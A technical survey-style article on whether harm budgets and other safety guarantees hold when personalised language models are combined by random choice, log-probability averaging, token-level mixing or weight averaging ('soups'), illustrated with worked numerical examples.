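# Whether Safety Constraints Survive When Personalised Language Models Are Merged or Mixed During Decoding

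## What is being combined, and what counts as a safety guarantee

Developers usually fit a language model, a program that continues text, to the tastes of an average user. Personalised alignment instead fits it to one person, who might prefer short answers or thorough ones. Training a separate model for each person costs too much, so researchers try to build personal models from existing parts. They average the weights (the learned numbers inside a network) of several models, each tuned to one preference, run several models side by side and combine their predictions for the next word, or steer a single model with a personal score while it writes. Below, a component model is a model used in such a combination, and the reference model is the shared starting model from which the components were tuned.

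Each part may come with some assurance that it is harmless. Whether that assurance still holds for the combination depends on what it covered, and people use "safety constraint" to mean several different things.

### Responses, token by token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a given prompt and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it, and repeats the step until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product, which Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, write out for models of this kind:

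p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

So for each prompt, a model amounts to an enormous list of possible responses with a probability beside each one.

Harm is a property of whole responses, since a phrase like "now mix it with" can be harmless or dangerous depending on what follows. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a finished response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and defines no score before the end. Methods for combining models, however, work on weights or next-token probabilities, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from this mismatch.

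### Rewards, costs and a user with two preferences

A reward model scores a response by how well it meets some preference. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with annotators picking the better response in each pair. Under the usual Bradley-Terry assumption, the chance that one response beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first response's reward minus the second's. A gap of 1 means annotators pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time.

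A cost model does the same for harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank the same responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and also label each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Rankings alone determine only the differences between scores, so the labels are used to set the zero point, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones.

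Now take a user, Ines, who wants her answers short and friendly, and who cares about both equally. Her preference weights (non-negative numbers that sum to one and say how much each preference counts) are ½ and ½. She asks how to clear a blocked drain. Suppose that the reference model can give only three answers, with these invented numbers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward for brevity | Reward for friendliness | Cost |
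|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and chatty, warns against mixing cleaners | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Short and dry, same warning | 0.40 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Very short and chatty, recommends two products that together release toxic gas | 0.10 | 2 | 1 | +3 |

The harmful answer scores well on both of her preferences, because leaving out a warning makes an answer shorter and neither reward model penalises the omission.

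### What tuning does to the probabilities

The standard way to tune a model towards a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned model's own responses, where p and p₀ are the probabilities of a response under the tuned model and the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more.

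This problem has an exact solution, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a short derivation. Define a candidate distribution

p*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Solve this for r and put the result back into the objective. What remains is β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p at all, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is p = p*. The tuned model is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over β, then renormalised.

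For Ines's brevity reward and β = 1, the three multipliers are 1, e and e². The probabilities become 0.21, 0.47 and 0.32, so the harmful answer rises from 10% to 32%. A smaller β raises it further. The harmful answer gets 19% at β = 2 and 61% at β = ½. A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that, as β approaches 0, all probability gathers on the highest-reward responses among those the reference model can produce.

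*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory, where Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005) derived it in different ways. *EXACT* (2026), a method for personalising a model during decoding, starts from the same expression. The derivation optimises over all possible distributions, whereas a developer adjusts one network's weights by gradient steps and stops at some point. Anything proved from the closed form therefore holds for ideal components, which real ones only approximate.

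### The harm budget and its multiplier

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, adds a limit on harm. Their stated aim is strict: maximise reward while no response the model generates has a positive cost. They then give this up, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee safety for all potential responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the same retreat. What Dai and colleagues solve is

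maximise the average reward, subject to average cost ≤ d,

where both averages run over the training prompts and the model's responses to them. The number d is the harm budget. (They fold it into the cost term and write the limit as zero; the form above is the common one in later work.)

Safe RLHF enforces its limit on average cost with a Lagrange multiplier λ, training the model on reward minus λ times cost. Training raises λ when the average cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. Over three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, the share of harmful responses on the paper's evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, by crowdworkers' labels. Safe RLHF also tests seven fixed weights on the cost, between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in comparisons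 judged by GPT-4.

With the divergence term included, the same closed form holds with r − λc in place of r, where c is the cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* and show that the average cost never rises as λ increases. They interpret λ as a penalty on harm. If the reward-only model already stays within budget, the right λ is zero; otherwise it is the value at which the average cost equals the budget. λ can be calibrated on a small set of prompts, without retraining.

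A fixed deduction of this kind is a harmlessness penalty, which is a term in a score, whereas a harm budget is a limit on an outcome. The penalty enforces the budget only when λ has the right value for the reward, β, reference model and prompts in use. If the reward changes and λ stays the same, the penalty may no longer keep harm within the budget.

A model can meet its safety budget and still often give a harmful answer. Ines's brevity model, tuned on reward alone at β = 1, has an average cost of 0.27 on her drain question. If the budget is set at zero, a multiplier of just over 0.08 is enough to meet it. The model then still has a 25% probability of giving the harmful answer, which tells Ines to fill her bathroom with toxic gas, because three harmless answers at a cost of −1 offset one harmful answer at +3.

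### Guarantees of three strengths

We call this weakest form the average-cost guarantee, which requires the mean cost of the model's responses over a given set of prompts to stay within budget. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls its characteristic failure "safety compensation". In the paper's example, responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, so the mean of −2.5 is within a budget of zero even though the second response is harmful. The same thing happens in trained models. The paper's experiment started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under the average limit brought no improvement because the model already met it.

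Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF does not certify that its limit on average cost holds. They test the finished model on held-out data and release it only if a statistical upper bound on the average cost stays below the limit. Otherwise, their procedure returns "No Solution Found". This gives more confidence that the average is within the limit, but low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones.

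Entesari and Fazlyab cap the share of safety examples on which a model degrades, relative to the reference model, by more than a set threshold. They prove with a short construction that limiting the mean degradation cannot limit this share. Suppose the mean must be at most 0.1 and any degradation over 1 is unacceptable. A model that degrades by 1.1 on 9% of examples and not at all on the rest has a mean of 0.099 and passes. Their constraint improves on a limit on the mean, but the share is still calculated over a whole set of examples. With a tolerance of 5%, a model could fail on every question about household chemicals if those questions made up less than 5% of the set.

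The per-prompt guarantee closes that gap by requiring the chance of a harmful response to stay below a limit ε for each prompt separately. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also works prompt by prompt. It starts from the observation that aligned models still have a small, non-zero probability of producing harmful output, and it computes formal bounds on that probability for one fixed prompt. A per-prompt limit also bounds the average cost. If harmless responses cost at most zero and no response costs more than C, the average cannot exceed ε times C. For Ines's numbers and ε = 1%, that is 0.03. A model that meets the per-prompt guarantee can therefore still slightly exceed an average budget of exactly zero, so the per-prompt guarantee is not strictly stronger than the average one.

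The last guarantee is the no-harm guarantee, under which the model never produces a harmful response, whatever the prompt. Dai and colleagues first stated this aim and then relaxed it. No penalty can achieve it, because an exponential is never zero. Under the closed form, every response that the reference model could give therefore keeps some probability, however large the penalty on harm. In Ines's case, a multiplier of 1 reduces the probability of the harmful answer to 0.8% and a multiplier of 2 reduces it to about 0.02%. Larger multipliers reduce it further, but never to zero, which would require removing the response outright.

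*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claiming such a guarantee. Its method, InferenceGuard, tracks the remaining harm budget as the model writes and, in theory, assigns an infinite cost to any response that uses it up. The paper assumes that costs are never negative, so nothing can offset harm already counted against the budget. Its theorem guarantees safety with a probability approaching one, but only if the problem is solved exactly. The working system approximates the solution with a small learned critic and a look-ahead search. This leaves a large gap on Alpaca-7B, where 91.04% of responses were safe. The rate was 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which Safe RLHF had already made fairly safe.

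However strong the guarantee, "harmful" in practice means that a cost model or safety classifier gave a response a bad score. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86% of test responses correctly. Even a perfect no-harm guarantee based on such a model would let through harmful responses that the model mislabels as safe.

### Where harmlessness sits in a personalised model

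Personalisation methods also differ in where they put harmlessness, and three arrangements cover the cases that follow.

In the first, tradable harmlessness, one component or reward represents harmlessness, and the user's preference weights decide how much it counts. Averaging methods such as rewarded soups and personalized soups fit this pattern because they take any list of objectives and any weights. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tuned models to six preferences, including concise, very informative, friendly and unfriendly responses, and merged them with weights that sum to one. None of the six concerned harmlessness, so any protection had to come from the starting model.

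Suppose Ines's service adds harmlessness as a third ingredient, with a reward equal to minus the cost, and gives each ingredient a third of the weight. At β = 1, the ideal model for the combined reward then gives the harmful answer 5% of the time. If she sets the harmlessness weight to zero and returns the other two to ½ each, it does so 23% of the time. The method follows her weights in both cases and offers no safety guarantee.

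Under a common constraint, the user cannot trade away harmlessness. The developer tunes every component under the same harm budget with the same cost model, and the user chooses only among components that have all passed. The same budget can still lead to different penalties. A model tuned for friendliness alone at β = 1 gives Ines the harmful answer 13% of the time and has an average cost of −0.46, so it meets a budget of zero with a multiplier of zero. The brevity model needed a multiplier of 0.08 to meet the same budget. The developer has checked that each model is within budget on its own, but Ines will receive answers from a combination of the two, whose distribution nobody has checked.

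A shared filter acts later, while the text is being written. It relies on a safety value function, which estimates from an unfinished response the chance that the finished response will be safe. In Einbinder and colleagues' method, any next token that would bring this value below a threshold gets probability zero, and the remaining tokens share its probability in proportion to their own. Suppose Ines's answer has reached "pour in" and the token "both" would lead to the harmful ending nine times in ten. The value after "both" is 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 removes that token. Einbinder and colleagues prove a per-prompt guarantee that, if the values are exact and at least one token always passes the filter, the chance of a safe response is at least the threshold for every prompt.

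However, their value function is the chance of a safe ending when the unfiltered base model writes the rest. When components are combined, the developer has to decide which system's endings the function should predict.

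## How a mixture of two safe models can be unsafe

Suppose two component models each stay within the same harm budget, and a user gives each a preference weight of ½. A combining rule has to turn the two models' response probabilities into a single list, a problem statisticians call opinion pooling. Of the two standard rules, linear pooling averages the probabilities, while logarithmic pooling averages their logarithms. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes simple averaging as a compromise between the inputs, whereas logarithmic rules increase confidence in an answer that several sources support. If that answer is harmful, its probability also increases.

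A constructed example shows how much. For one prompt, two models can give only three responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B (harmless) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| H (harmful) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose H has a harm score of 1 and the others have 0, so a model's average score is its chance of giving H. With a harm budget of 0.10, both models pass.

### Picking one component for the whole response

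Under linear pooling, a response y has probability w₁·p₁(y) + w₂·p₂(y), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' distributions and w₁ and w₂ are the preference weights. To sample from this mixture, a program can pick one model at random before the first token, with probabilities w₁ and w₂, and use that model to write the entire response. It doesn't need to compute the sum.

A model's average cost is the sum, over all responses, of each response's cost times its probability. The mixture's probabilities are a weighted average of the components' probabilities, so its average cost is the same weighted average of their average costs. If each component's average cost is at most d, so is the mixture's. In the example, the chance of H is 9% whatever the weights.

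In reinforcement learning, it is standard to choose one policy (a rule for picking actions) at random before an episode starts and keep it until the episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) uses this method to meet several limits at once, such as a cap on distance travelled and a cap on the chance of hitting a rock in a grid world. It works whenever the permitted outcomes form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of two permitted outcomes is also permitted. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives a short proof that treats the random choice as a coin flip and adds up the two cases. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) notes that the property holds for any quantity that is an expected value.

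The per-prompt guarantee survives for the same reason, applied to one prompt at a time. The no-harm guarantee survives if every component has it.

If each model's harm is limited only on average across prompts, a mixture can exceed that limit when its weights depend on the prompt. Suppose that cooking and cleaning questions are equally common. Model 1 gives harmful answers to 2% of cooking questions and 18% of cleaning questions, and model 2 does the reverse, so each averages 10%. A service that sends every cleaning question to model 1 and every cooking question to model 2 gives harmful answers 18% of the time. A service could easily route questions this way by accident if it guessed a user's preferences from the question.

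Random choice also offers no protection against a bad component. If one of three components always gives harmful answers, an equal mixture gives them a third of the time. And it is a poor way to personalise. Ines wanted each answer to be both short and friendly, but she would get the brevity model's answer half the time and the friendliness model's answer the other half.

### Averaging the logarithms

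Logarithmic pooling multiplies the components' probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales:

m(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ · p₂(y)^w₂ / S.

S is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. It measures the overlap of the components, equalling one when they give identical probabilities and falling towards zero as they put their probability on different responses. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) traces the rule to Genest and Zidek's 1986 work on opinion pooling and relates it to Hinton's 2002 "product of experts".

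With equal weights, the product for each response is √(p₁ × p₂). For A and for B that is √(0.90 × 0.01), or about 0.095. For H, the harmful answer, it is 0.09, because both models give H that probability. The three products add up to about 0.28, and dividing by this sum gives H a probability of about 32% in the combined model, compared with 9% in each original model.

A and B lose most of their probability because each is a response that one of the models almost never gives. H is neither model's most likely response, but it is the only one that both models give with any regularity. Rescaling then multiplies every product, including the one for the harmful response, by 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

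Unequal weights reduce the effect without removing it:

| Weight on model 1 | Overlap | Harm with random choice | Harm with log-averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 9% | 32% |

Even a user who puts only a tenth of the weight on model 2 ends up over the 10% limit.

Constraints on average cost are even less reliable when costs can be negative. The cost scale from Ines's drain question assigns −1 to a harmless answer and +3 to a harmful one. On that scale, each component has an average cost of −0.64 over the three responses, well within a budget of zero, but their log-average has an average cost of +0.29, which exceeds it.

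Some mixtures of safe models remain safe. Ines's own two models, tuned at β = 1 to a budget of zero, give the harmful answer 25% and 13% of the time. Their equal log-average gives it 20% of the time and has an average cost of −0.19, which is within the budget. Their overlap is 0.90 because they spread their probability over the same few answers.

### A bound from the overlap

The overlap also gives a general limit on how unsafe a log-average can be. Suppose that each component has a probability of at most ε of giving a harmful response to a given prompt.

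A weighted geometric mean is never larger than the weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers. So for each harmful response, the product of powers is at most the weighted average of the components' probabilities. Adding this up over all harmful responses, the products total at most the weighted average of the components' chances of harm, which is at most ε. Rescaling divides by S, and therefore

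chance of harm under the log-average ≤ ε / S.

In the example, ε = 0.09 and S = 0.28 give a bound of 32%, which equals the true figure because both models give H the same probability. Someone who knew only that each model met its 10% limit would get a bound of 36%.

The same argument covers average cost, as long as no cost is negative. If costs can go as low as −b, we can add b to every cost and apply the argument, and the bound becomes (d + b)/S − b for components with average cost at most d. On Ines's scale, b is 1 and the components' average cost is −0.64, which again gives +0.29.

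In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use the same quantity to limit the copying of copyrighted text. They split a training set in two and train a model on each half, so at least one model never sees a copyrighted text that occurs only once. They then combine the models by taking either the equal-weight geometric mean or the smaller of the two probabilities for each response, and rescaling. For the geometric mean, they show that the rescaling factor is the overlap defined above, which equals one minus the squared Hellinger distance between the two models' distributions. For the smaller-of-two rule, they prove that the combination's chance of copying a text is at most that of the model that never saw it, divided by the rescaling factor, so only one of the two models needs to be safe for any given text.

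In one of their constructed cases, mixing removes the unwanted behaviour entirely. Each model reproduces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both models share. Both combining rules return exactly the shared distribution, so neither memorised text ever appears.

Under the smaller-of-two rule, A, B and H get probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, so after rescaling the harmful response H has a probability of 82%. The rule protects against harmful responses that only one model is likely to give. Here the models share their harmful response and differ on the harmless ones, so the rule makes the harmful response more likely.

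The realistic case for personalised models is probably somewhere in between, but there are good reasons to expect shared harm. The components come from one reference model and so start with the same harmful tendencies. If the developer used the same cost model for all of them, any harmful answer it mistakes for a safe one goes unpenalised in every component. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) similarly expect their method to help more against backdoors, which an attacker plants in particular models, than against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models regardless of who trained them.

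Kalai and colleagues' method avoids the damage caused by rescaling because it can decline to answer. It draws a candidate from a randomly chosen component and accepts it with high probability when enough of the components could plausibly have produced it. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The paper proves that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s components, where s is the number of components the developer is willing to assume are safe.

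With s = 1 and a single round, the method applied to the example returns H 9% of the time, A and B 1% each, and no answer 89% of the time. The probability of harm stays at 9% because the method gives no answer in the remaining cases, whereas the log-average would redistribute that 89% among H, A and B. More rounds make an answer more likely and raise the bound on harm accordingly.

Kalai and colleagues' test with images shows the favourable case. Two sources produced ordinary pictures, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Their method returned none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. No failures in 30 prompts is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 12%, and they present the test as a sanity check. *Towards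 Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by excluding models its algorithm identifies as unsafe for a task. It keeps the principle that responses supported by more models carry lower risk, which does not address H.

The bound also tends to weaken as responses get longer, because the overlap shrinks. Kalai and colleagues warn that for language models the overlap may be exponentially small in the length of the output. Suppose two models have an overlap of 0.99 at every token, whatever came before. Over 200 tokens, the overlap of whole responses is 0.13, so a 0.1% limit on harm becomes a bound of about 0.75%. Over 1,000 tokens, the overlap is about 0.00004 and the bound exceeds 100%, which makes it useless. The true harm may still be small, as in the copyright case, but the bound cannot be used to show that.

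The bound also covers only one prompt at a time. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes this criticism of the copyright guarantee, which offers no protection against a user who sends many prompts. The same problem applies to harmful responses. If each request has an independent 1% chance of producing one, a hundred requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

### The penalty carries over but the budget does not

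Why would anyone use log-averaging, then? For ideal components it gives exactly the model that tuning on the combined reward would have given. Suppose that each component is the closed-form solution for its own reward rᵢ, and that all of them share the reference model p₀, the KL coefficient β, the cost c and the penalty multiplier λ:

pᵢ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp((rᵢ(y) − λc(y)) / β).

Raise each to the power of its weight and multiply. The weights sum to one, so the powers of p₀ multiply back to p₀, and the penalties add up to one full penalty:

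m(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) − λc(y)) / β).

This is the ideal tuned model for the user's weighted reward, with the original harmlessness penalty intact. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives the rule for weighted rewards and bases its decoding method on it. The same algebra holds when a shared penalty is added. If the component models have different penalty multipliers, the multiplier of their log-average is the weighted average of theirs. Ines's two models had multipliers of about 0.08 and zero, so their equal mixture has a multiplier of about 0.04.

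The penalty on harm is the same in every mixture as in every component, but a mixture can still exceed the budget because a multiplier that was high enough for each separate reward may be too low for their average. In the three-response example, model 1's reward lifts A far above H, and model 2's reward lifts B far above H. Averaging the rewards halves each lift, so H looks much better by comparison.

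In the equal mixture, the odds of H against a harmless response are 0.322 to 0.678, or 0.474. A 10% limit allows odds of at most 0.111, so the odds must fall by a factor of 4.27. Since H has a cost of 1 and the other responses have a cost of 0, raising the multiplier by δ divides the odds by e^(δ/β). Meeting the limit therefore requires an increase of β ln 4.27, or about 1.45β. The required increase is 0.92β for a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.32β for one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

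The developer could add 1.45β for everyone. The limit would then hold for every user, because equal weights are the worst case in this symmetrical example. But this would also lower model 1's own chance of harm from 9% to 2.3%. The penalty would be much heavier than someone using only model 1 needs, and a heavier penalty usually reduces helpfulness somewhat.

The alternative is to calibrate the multiplier for each set of weights. Chittepu and colleagues reduce the calibration to minimising a convex function of λ whose slope is the budget minus the current average cost. In the example, the slope at the inherited multiplier is 0.10 − 0.32 = −0.22, and a negative slope means λ is too low. A binary search finds the λ at which the slope is zero. The search has to run again whenever the weights change, and it restores only the average-cost guarantee.

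### Responses that one component rules out

Log-averaging preserves zero probabilities better than random choice does. It multiplies the components' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, so if any component with a positive weight gives a response zero probability, the mixture never gives that response, however much the other components favour it. The copyright example works this way because each model gave zero probability to the text the other had memorised.

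Random choice has the opposite property. A response disappears from the mixture only if every component rules it out.

A log-average has the no-harm guarantee if one component gives every harmful response zero probability and the user cannot set that component's weight to zero. A very small probability is not enough. Suppose a cautious component gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million and another component gives it a probability of one half. With a weight of 0.1 on the cautious component, the product is 0.000001^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.13. Dividing by the overlap, which is at most one, cannot lower this, so the mixture gives the harmful response at least 13% of the time.

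A penalty never lowers a response's probability to exactly zero, so excluding a response takes a hard rule, such as a filter that deletes tokens. If two components with such rules each exclude everything the other allows, the mixture has no responses left.

### Averaging one token at a time

The analysis so far combined the probabilities of whole responses. Practical systems can't sum S over every possible response from a real model, so they combine the components at each token and rescale over the vocabulary. This changes which text the components have to continue.

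In a second constructed example, a response has two tokens, an opening that is either X or Y and an ending that is either safe or harmful. Model 1 opens with X 99% of the time, and model 2 opens with Y 99% of the time. Each model always ends safely after its own usual opening, but ends harmfully 90% of the time after the other model's usual opening. Each model alone therefore produces a harmful response 1% × 90% = 0.9% of the time, and picking one model to write the whole response gives the same rate.

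Now suppose the models, weights and coin stay the same, but the coin is flipped at every token, which is the same as averaging the models' next-token probabilities. The opening is X or Y with equal probability. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the ending comes from the model that almost never uses that opening, and 90% of those endings are harmful. The mixture therefore causes harm 45% of the time, fifty times as often as either model alone.

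Logit mixing, which averages the log-probabilities of the next token and rescales, gives a less predictable result. If each model has zero probability of a harmful ending after its own opening, the mixture never ends harmfully, because the geometric mean of zero and any other number is zero. If that probability is instead 1%, the geometric mean is √(0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.095 for a harmful ending and √(0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.315 for a safe one. After rescaling, the mixture ends harmfully 23% of the time, compared with 1.9% for each model alone.

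Log-averaging whole responses would also give 23% here, but it generally gives different results from logit mixing, and the overlap bound covers only the first method. Suppose both models open with X half the time and with Y half the time. After Y, both give the same safe ending. After X, each gives A, B or H with its probabilities from the first table. Each model causes harm 4.5% of the time, and the overlap of whole responses is 0.64. Log-averaging whole responses gives a 7% chance of harm, which the bound allows, but logit mixing gives 16%.

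The whole-response version produces less harm because it opens with X only about 22% of the time, since the two models assign different probabilities to what follows X. Logit mixing opens with X half the time because the models assign the same probabilities to the opening, and it chooses the opening before reaching the part where they differ.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem for agents that learn from rewards. Averaging two agents' estimates of each action's value assumes that both can later collect their full rewards at once, so it overestimates actions that lead to situations where the agents would choose differently. The paper derives the exact correction, which accumulates the expected future disagreement between the agents. In one experiment, a point moves around a plane with three reward areas. One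 area gives a reward of 1 on the first task only, another gives 1 on the second task only, and a third, in the opposite direction, gives 0.75 on both. The third area is best for an equal mixture, but both agents initially prefer to head down and left, towards the areas that reward only one of them. Uncorrected averaging does the same, while the corrected version goes to the shared area. The correction needs extra training and becomes considerably more difficult with more than two agents.

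A mixture of language models can also produce text that none of its components would normally write. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) reports that performance dropped very sharply when the combination included more than two specialised models. The combined model often went on producing gibberish after what looked like a complete piece of code, probably because its components tend to stop at different points, though the paper does not test this explanation. The failure affected the code's quality, not its safety, but a model that has run past its usual stopping point is in the same position as model 1 after opening Y.

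A limit on average cost does little to control what a model does after an opening it rarely writes. If a model writes an opening with probability q and causes harm a fraction h of the time afterwards, the opening adds q × h to its overall chance of harm. A 1% limit therefore only requires h to be at most 1% divided by q, so h can be 100% for any opening the model writes 1% of the time or less. A 1% limit on each prompt has the same weakness. In the original example, 90% of model 1's responses that start with Y are harmful, but it meets the limit because it rarely starts with Y, whereas the mixture does so half the time.

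Training and testing tend to miss such openings because they usually rely on the model's own responses. If an opening comes up once in 10,000 responses, a test of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing it. Each component could pass that test with no harmful responses, and their token-by-token average would still start every response with an opening that is rare for one of them.

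## Averaging the weights of models tuned to single preferences

Running several models together multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of models. Weight interpolation avoids this by averaging each learned weight across the models. The result, often called a soup, is a single model that takes no more computation to run than one of its components.

Despite this saving, averaging weights makes harm harder to predict. Random choice and log-averaging compute the combined probabilities directly from the components' probabilities, so the mixture's harm can be calculated. A soup's probabilities come from averaged weights that nobody trained, and in general no formula links them to what the components would have answered.

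### Rewarded soups, step by step

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced weight averaging for models tuned to different rewards, with the aim of producing a range of trade-offs between those rewards. Earlier researchers had averaged models trained for the same objective with different settings, mainly to improve accuracy.

The developer starts with one pre-trained model, usually after tuning it to follow instructions, and makes a copy for each reward. Each copy then goes through its own reinforcement learning run with its own reward, so N rewards take N runs. Next comes the averaging,

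θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + a_Nθ_N,

where θᵢ stands for all the weights of component i, and the merging coefficients a₁ to a_N are non-negative and sum to one. Finally, the developer tries many sets of coefficients, scores each soup with the user's reward on validation prompts, and keeps the best. A simpler option is to set the coefficients equal to the user's preference weights. In an image-captioning experiment, both choices came close to the best soup available.

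The alternative is to retrain a model on the weighted sum of rewards for every set of preference weights, which means a training run for each kind of user. With soups, adding a new user requires only some test runs.

The shared starting model matters because fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so the components stay close to one another. Averaging models trained separately from scratch generally doesn't work.

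Choosing coefficients on validation data can make the merged model less safe. In Ines's drain question, the answer that would produce toxic gas scored well for both brevity and friendliness. If the validation score covers only those two rewards, a soup that gives that answer more often will score higher. A developer can add a harm test at this step, but the basic method doesn't include one.

In their language experiments, Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, by training low-rank adapters (small added matrices that hold all the changes). The tasks included summarising news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. For summaries, one reward model scored completeness and another scored factual accuracy. When the soups are plotted by their two scores, they form a curve, or front, from one component to the other. These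 fronts ran above the straight line between the components.

The comparison with retraining used hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news summaries the soups scored 0.367 and the retrained models 0.340. On Reddit summaries the soups were slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Two training runs therefore did about as well as a whole series. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long, though, so harm that develops over a long answer had little chance to appear.

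### Personalized soups

Later in 2023, Jang and colleagues applied the same kind of merging to personal taste, using three pairs of opposing preferences. An answer can suit an elementary school student or only a PhD student in the field, be concise or very informative, and be friendly and funny or unfriendly. A simulated user picks one preference from each pair, which gives eight combinations.

The starting model was Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a given preference. Reward models were trained on these choices, and also learned to rank these answers above a neutral one, and the neutral one above a negative one. A separate reinforcement learning run then tuned a model to each preference, and the weights of the chosen models were merged when a user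 needed them.

Jang and colleagues compared six methods on 50 open-ended prompts, with GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers as judges. The judges compared two answers on one preference at a time, and the answer with more points over the three preferences won. These are the shares of decided comparisons won by personalized soups:

| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 59.9% | 60.6% |
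| Ordinary RLHF on general preferences | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Tulu-7B with the preferences in the prompt | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| One model trained on all six preferences by imitation | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| One model trained by reinforcement learning on all eight combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

The two kinds of judge disagreed about the last row. Each figure comes from at most 400 comparisons (50 prompts for eight simulated users), so the margin of error is at least about five points either way, and several of these leads are within it. Jang and colleagues also used those 50 prompts to choose which training checkpoint to evaluate, which probably inflates the trained models' results.

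Averaging has its clearest advantage when new preferences are added. When Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic style, the number of combinations rose to 16. Averaging needed two new training runs, while the single model had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. The averaged models then won 59% of comparisons against the single model, excluding ties, with GPT-4 as judge.

Soups became a standard baseline for combining objectives. In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared them with logit mixing and proved a theorem about their limits. Other researchers have directly tested merged models for harm and designed merging rules to protect safety.

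### What linear mode connectivity would guarantee

Rame and colleagues built their method on linear mode connectivity, the property that a soup scores at least as well as the average of its components' scores. Write R_k(θ) for the average of reward k over the test prompts when a model with weights θ answers them. Linear mode connectivity then requires

R_k(a₁θ₁ + … + a_Nθ_N) ≥ a₁R_k(θ₁) + … + a_N R_k(θ_N)

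for every choice of coefficients and every reward k used in training.

Suppose that this also holds for a harmlessness reward R_H, equal to minus the cost. A weighted average is never below its smallest entry, so

R_H(soup) ≥ a₁R_H(θ₁) + … + a_N R_H(θ_N) ≥ the lowest R_H among the components.

The soup is then at least as harmless, on average, as its worst component, so if every component's average harm is at most the limit d, the soup's is too.

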